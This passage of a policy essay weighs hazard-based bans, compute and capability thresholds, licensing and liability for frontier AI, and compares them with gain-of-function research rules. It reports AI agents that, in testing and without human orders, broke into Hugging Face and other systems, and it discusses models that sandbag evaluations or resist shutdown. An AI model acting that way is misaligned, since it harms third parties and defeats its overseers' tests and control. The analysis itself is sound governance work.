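Even under the exemptions, researchers must follow ethical standards and other EU law, according to the same recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists who publish code or models alongside their papers may unintentionally bring themselves under the Act. A company that starts using an unreleased model in its own business may also lose the exemption, because it has arguably put the model into service.

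The 2024 text of Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic both meant their models to stay inside one during their tests. A European company that had the same accident with an unreleased model would therefore have a good argument that the exemption still applied. The argument would be weaker for a model already on the market.

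The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has an AI treaty with a more cautious exemption. Under Article 3(3), the treaty does not apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report confirms that the drafters meant the exemption to apply only on those conditions (Council of Europe, 2024).

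That exception works like a hazard test because it depends on the testing's possible effects, not its purpose. A test that could expose strangers' private data might well lose the exemption. Developers would still have to recognise the risk beforehand, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did.

The treaty has little practical force so far. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By 23 October 2026, twenty countries and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU has also declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, so the AI Act's broader research exemption may decide most European cases anyway.

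The treaty also excludes national defence and lets governments leave out activities that protect their national security. It could therefore exempt a military model built to attack power stations, the one model that a clause based on the BWC would clearly ban.

The prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant to become a product, and it harmed another company while its developers were still testing it. It was reasonable to exempt research if harm begins only when people start using a finished product, but that is only roughly true for most software, and it was not true of this prototype.

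### Is loss of control the right worry?

Many people think a treaty should not be built around loss of control. Perhaps the best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They consider catastrophe from a misaligned model by far the most speculative risk they discuss. Instead of restricting who may build powerful models, they want societies to become more resilient, for example by strengthening defences that would work against an attack from any source.

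They wrote before the incidents of 2026, which support them in some respects. Ordinary management failures played a large part. Staff missed warnings, and nobody checked whether a connection was closed. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that tighter controls and better training can overcome this kind of risk. A model could probably cause a catastrophe only if it kept operating despite serious efforts to stop it, and the incidents do not show one doing that.

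But the incidents also weaken the claim that the danger is speculative. Hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that no human had ordered, and the company running them took days to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one can derive a probability of catastrophe from this, but it is a reason for governments to consider the possibility when they draft rules that may last for decades, as the BWC has.

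Others accept that AI could be catastrophic but worry more about the people who use it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the BBC in February 2025 that he feared a hostile state or a terrorist would use AI to harm innocent people. This concern doesn't depend on what a model might do on its own, and the 2025 attacks with Claude show that such misuse already happens. OpenAI also expects others to carry out deliberate attacks using abilities like those of its July models.

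Schmidt may well be right about which danger is greater, but the imaginary clause would not help much with it. The clause would ban models built for attacks but leave commercial ones on sale, and a terrorist is more likely to use a model that a company built for peaceful purposes than to train one from scratch.

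## What a ban based on hazard would require for AI

A hazard test would apply regardless of a developer's good intentions, so it could cover the commercial models that a ban based on purpose would leave on sale. Whoever drafted it would have to settle what triggers the rule, what counts as proof, who decides, when work must stop, and what happens to a company that refuses. The American policy on dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research answers all five questions for federally funded laboratories, though not always clearly. For AI, the answers so far come mostly from company policies, European law and bills that Congress has not passed.

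### What should trigger the rule

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵ (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The model's developer must assess and reduce that risk. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

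A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, which makes this threshold easier to check in advance than the trigger in any rule on enhanced pathogens. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is under it.

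But the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to outside estimates. A company that repeated that training today would cross the line, even though its model would be much weaker than many smaller, newer ones. The line could also miss a small model that becomes dangerous when thousands of copies work together, as OpenAI's agents did in July, because running a model does not count as training.

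A fixed compute limit also becomes less effective over time. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, four years would bring six halvings, so developers could match a model's performance with about one sixty-fourth of the compute. The U.S. government plans to review its DGOF policy at least every four years, and an AI limit on the same schedule would be badly out of date before anyone revised it.

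Company safety policies use measured capability instead. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve. Under OpenAI's policy, a model can reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at that level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers with limits on its cyber abilities, so a "Critical" rating did not require the company to keep the model in the laboratory.

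OpenAI also wants Congress to regulate based on capability. Lehane (2026) sets out the company's request for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

A capability trigger tracks danger more closely than a compute trigger does, but it depends on the quality of the test. A harmless model might score well because its training data included the answers. A dangerous one might score badly because the testers did not know how to bring out its full abilities, or because it detected the test and deliberately underperformed. Testing can also cause harm directly, as it did in the July attack on Hugging Face.

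An AI ban modeled on the DGOF definition would be triggered by expected outcomes. It might cover work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a model that can attack protected systems unprompted or prevent people from shutting it down, if serious harm to society could follow. The ban would apply before the model was tested, but it could unintentionally cover some safety research. Researchers sometimes train a model to deceive so that they can test ways of detecting deception. Because they are seeking a dangerous property, they might break the rule if the model were large enough.

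The same trigger would miss a company that trains a model to write better office software and unexpectedly gets one that is very good at breaking into computer systems. The word "achieves" would cover that model, but only after someone noticed what it could do.

Some American legislators have proposed using spending and revenue to decide which AI systems to regulate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing. An operator offering such a system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it,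 because a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

| Trigger | Example | Could wrongly catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act | An inefficient model with modest abilities | A small model running as thousands of cooperating copies |
| Measured capability | OpenAI's "Critical" level | A model that had seen the test answers | A model that does harm during the test |
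| Expected outcome | DGOF definition | A deceptive model built to study deception | An ability that nobody predicted |
| Cost and revenue | AI Kill Switch Act | An expensive model with no dangerous skills | A model still in development |

Lawmakers could use a compute threshold to select which projects a regulator examines, since compute is known before training starts. The regulator could then use capability tests and expert forecasts to decide which of those projects may continue. A project above the threshold whose model lacked dangerous abilities would be delayed but could still go ahead.

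### Who has to prove what

Under the DGOF policy, a project must go to the review board if it has a more than trivial chance of a dangerous outcome, and it can't receive federal money if the risk is substantial. Applicants have to show that their work falls below both thresholds. Four recent proposals on AI would also disregard the developer's purpose, but they differ greatly in where they place the burden of proof.

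In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that could outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably. Developers would therefore have to persuade both the public and most of the relevant scientists before they could proceed. The statement, only a few lines long, does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met.

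Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Under a permanent ban, superintelligent AI would stay illegal even if it were proven safe, unless Congress changed the law.

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, has drafted an international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's figure and about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how people used them. Existing safe applications would stay available.

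Under this draft, inspectors would need to show only that a developer had exceeded the limit, not that the particular model was dangerous, and the developer could not argue in defense that the model was harmless. This resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's cap on nerve agents. The agreement would also stop many models that pose little danger, which its supporters accept in exchange for a rule that inspectors can apply.

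OpenAI called in September 2026 for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years. Under such a requirement, the developer of each model would have to show that continuing to train it was acceptably safe.

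OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to demonstrate safeguards before crossing each new threshold, and suggest perplexity as a measure. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers can measure it throughout training, but it does not show which dangerous skills a model has learned.

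A safety case based on tests alone would need very many tests. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Suppose a regulator wanted 95 per cent confidence that a new model would do this less than once in a million runs. By the same statistical rule that applied to laboratory infections, the developer would need about three million runs with no break-ins. Even that would prove little if the tests were easier than real work or if the model behaved better when it knew it was being watched. A convincing case would also need evidence about containment and how the model makes decisions.

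The MIRI draft is the easiest of the four to enforce and the most likely to stop harmless work. A safety case allows models to be judged individually, but the quality of that judgment depends on the reviewer. If a company reviews its own safety case, it can lower the standard whenever a competitor gets ahead.

### Who decides

Under the DGOF policy, the funding agency decides after a review board makes a recommendation, and WHO's committees review proposals to work with live smallpox virus. In AI, the developer still makes most of the decisions.

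The federal government has been moving towards a larger role. Under a June order, it asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The period was 90 days in an earlier draft. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that testing should be mandatory and should also cover loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

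By September, Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would override state AI laws, let the federal government block unsafe models, and impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place. Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, independent organisations would check the models. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment.

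Testing before internal use is important because the prototype that led the July attack was never meant for customers, so a regulator who looked only at finished products would not have seen it. Embedded evaluators might have seen it, but they would need the authority to act on it. OpenAI's own staff noticed warning signs in May and June and let the tests continue.

### When work must stop

A scientist who finds that her federally funded project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. American AI developers have no general legal duty to do the same. California requires large developers to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but does not require them to stop work. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall it,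 but that power does not help much with a model still in the laboratory.

Developers have voluntarily paused or delayed work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. It also tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

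Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors that then do the same. Amodei has suggested that a law might require a delay of 60 to 90 days.

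The length of the wait makes a large difference. If each generation of models took 90 days to build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 16 per cent, to 104 days, and a 90-day wait would double it. Both figures assume that the company does nothing useful during the wait. Its staff could keep working with older models, so the real delay would be shorter.

The companies deserve some credit for these pauses, which delayed them in a very competitive business. The pauses also show that stopping is technically possible. But the company that starts a pause decides when it ends, which is what Wain-Hobson disliked about the flu researchers' moratorium in 2012. A company under more financial pressure might end its pause sooner.

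SAFE would turn some of this into law. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. At Epoch's rate, developers would need about a fifth of the compute for the same performance by then.

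### The missing lever

The American ban on DGOF research has force because few universities could afford to lose their federal grants. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that five to ten American firms are building frontier AI systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars per system. These firms raise their money from investors and customers, so most of their work would go on as before if the government refused to fund it. Cancelling their government contracts would hurt more, but a company could choose to do without them.

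In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. It also does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

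CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since set deadlines for their promises. On 3 December they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by then. This is more than most voluntary agreements achieve in two months. But each company picks and pays its own auditor, and the accord itself has no penalty for a company that ignores a bad report.

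Under existing laws, California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan for complying with both laws, covers its released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight.

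The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. An operator that only just met the bill's revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, less than either fine. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could defy an emergency order for some time if it thought it was about to win the AI race.

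Governments have more control over AI through its hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from very few suppliers, and buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A government could make access to chips depend on inspection, as in the MIRI draft, and a developer without them could not continue for long. Governments have no equivalent control in biology, because laboratories that enhance pathogens use much the same equipment as those that do not. So although a funding ban suits biology better, a hazard test could be easier to enforce for AI, which depends on a few physical supplies.

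### Benefits and safety research

Anthropic supports giving government the power to block or deter dangerous deployments, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warns against regulatory power that is too broad or heavy-handed. The American Society for Microbiology made a similar complaint about the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. A cap on compute would be especially broad, because it could stop a model that might help find cancer drugs.

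Under a cap, people would keep the models they already have, and society would still get the benefits of later ones after a delay. But a patient who dies while the cap is in force would never get them. A ban is worth that harm only if the danger is large enough. Nobody can calculate how large it is, so the sensible course is to keep any outright ban narrow and let developers of other models make a case for them.

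A ban could also stop research that makes AI safer. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers who could not build or study them might not learn how to prevent it. But if the law exempted anyone who claimed to be doing safety research, the ban would again depend on the purpose of the work, and the tests that went wrong in 2026 would have been exempt.

Governments could follow the example of the smallpox rules by confining work on the most dangerous models to a few inspected sites and asking whether the work could be done with a weaker model. A contained model might still get out, but there would be few places to watch.

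### Competition and cheating

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the best-known case against stopping altogether, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, provide for embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and set rules to pace progress.

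He runs a company that would lose a great deal in a pause, but that does not make him wrong about competition. If American firms stopped and Chinese firms did not, the danger would remain and the United States would have less influence over it. Casar and others answer that slowing down is not enough if the result is still a system nobody can control. They are right that slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to learn how to control the system, and a delay of a fixed number of days does not guarantee that they will.

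The objection is much stronger against a permanent national ban than against modest domestic rules. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes pacing as controlling when developers in a given place build AI above a set level of capability. The group's earlier plan put an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules. A country that already inspects its own developers would also have something credible to offer in negotiations. Mutual interest keeps smallpox inspections going, and it could help here too, since neither the United States nor China would benefit from an AI system that escaped its government's control.

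An international limit would still need verification. Large data centres are easy to find, and inspectors can count chips, unlike viruses. It is harder to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers. As methods improve, training a prohibited model will take fewer chips, so inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller sites.

The MIRI draft tries to address this by also banning dangerous AI research. That closes a gap, but such a ban is hard to verify because inspectors can't count ideas, and a promising one can fit in a notebook. The same difficulty probably defeated Britain's research clause in the BWC negotiations. Limits on chips look enforceable for some years, but a research ban would depend heavily on scientists reporting one another.

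### Licensing and liability

A licence forbids an activity until a regulator approves it. MONITOR would require developers of advanced models to get a licence before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Licensing addresses much of the complaint that a ban would be too broad, because a developer with a good safety case can go ahead. It suits an industry with five to ten major firms far better than it would thousands of biology laboratories. However, a licence for release comes too late to prevent harm during development, so the regulator would need to be involved from the start of training.

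Liability makes developers pay for the damage they cause. SAFE would hold them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which seems to describe what happened to Hugging Face. Courts would not need to predict anything or set a compute threshold, and companies would have a reason to look for dangers that regulators had missed.

Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected cost to society is $100 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $10 billion. It would have little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover it all, and no payment would help people who had died.

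Licensing from the start of training is therefore the better main rule for the most capable models, with liability for the smaller harms that will happen anyway. A ban makes sense for systems whose developers cannot make a credible safety case, which for now probably includes anything like superintelligence. A regulator could impose the ban by refusing a licence and lift it if the evidence improved.

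Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. SAFE was still a discussion draft, with one Republican among its sponsors, and any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring cautions in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues point out in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the states may move faster, since Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November.
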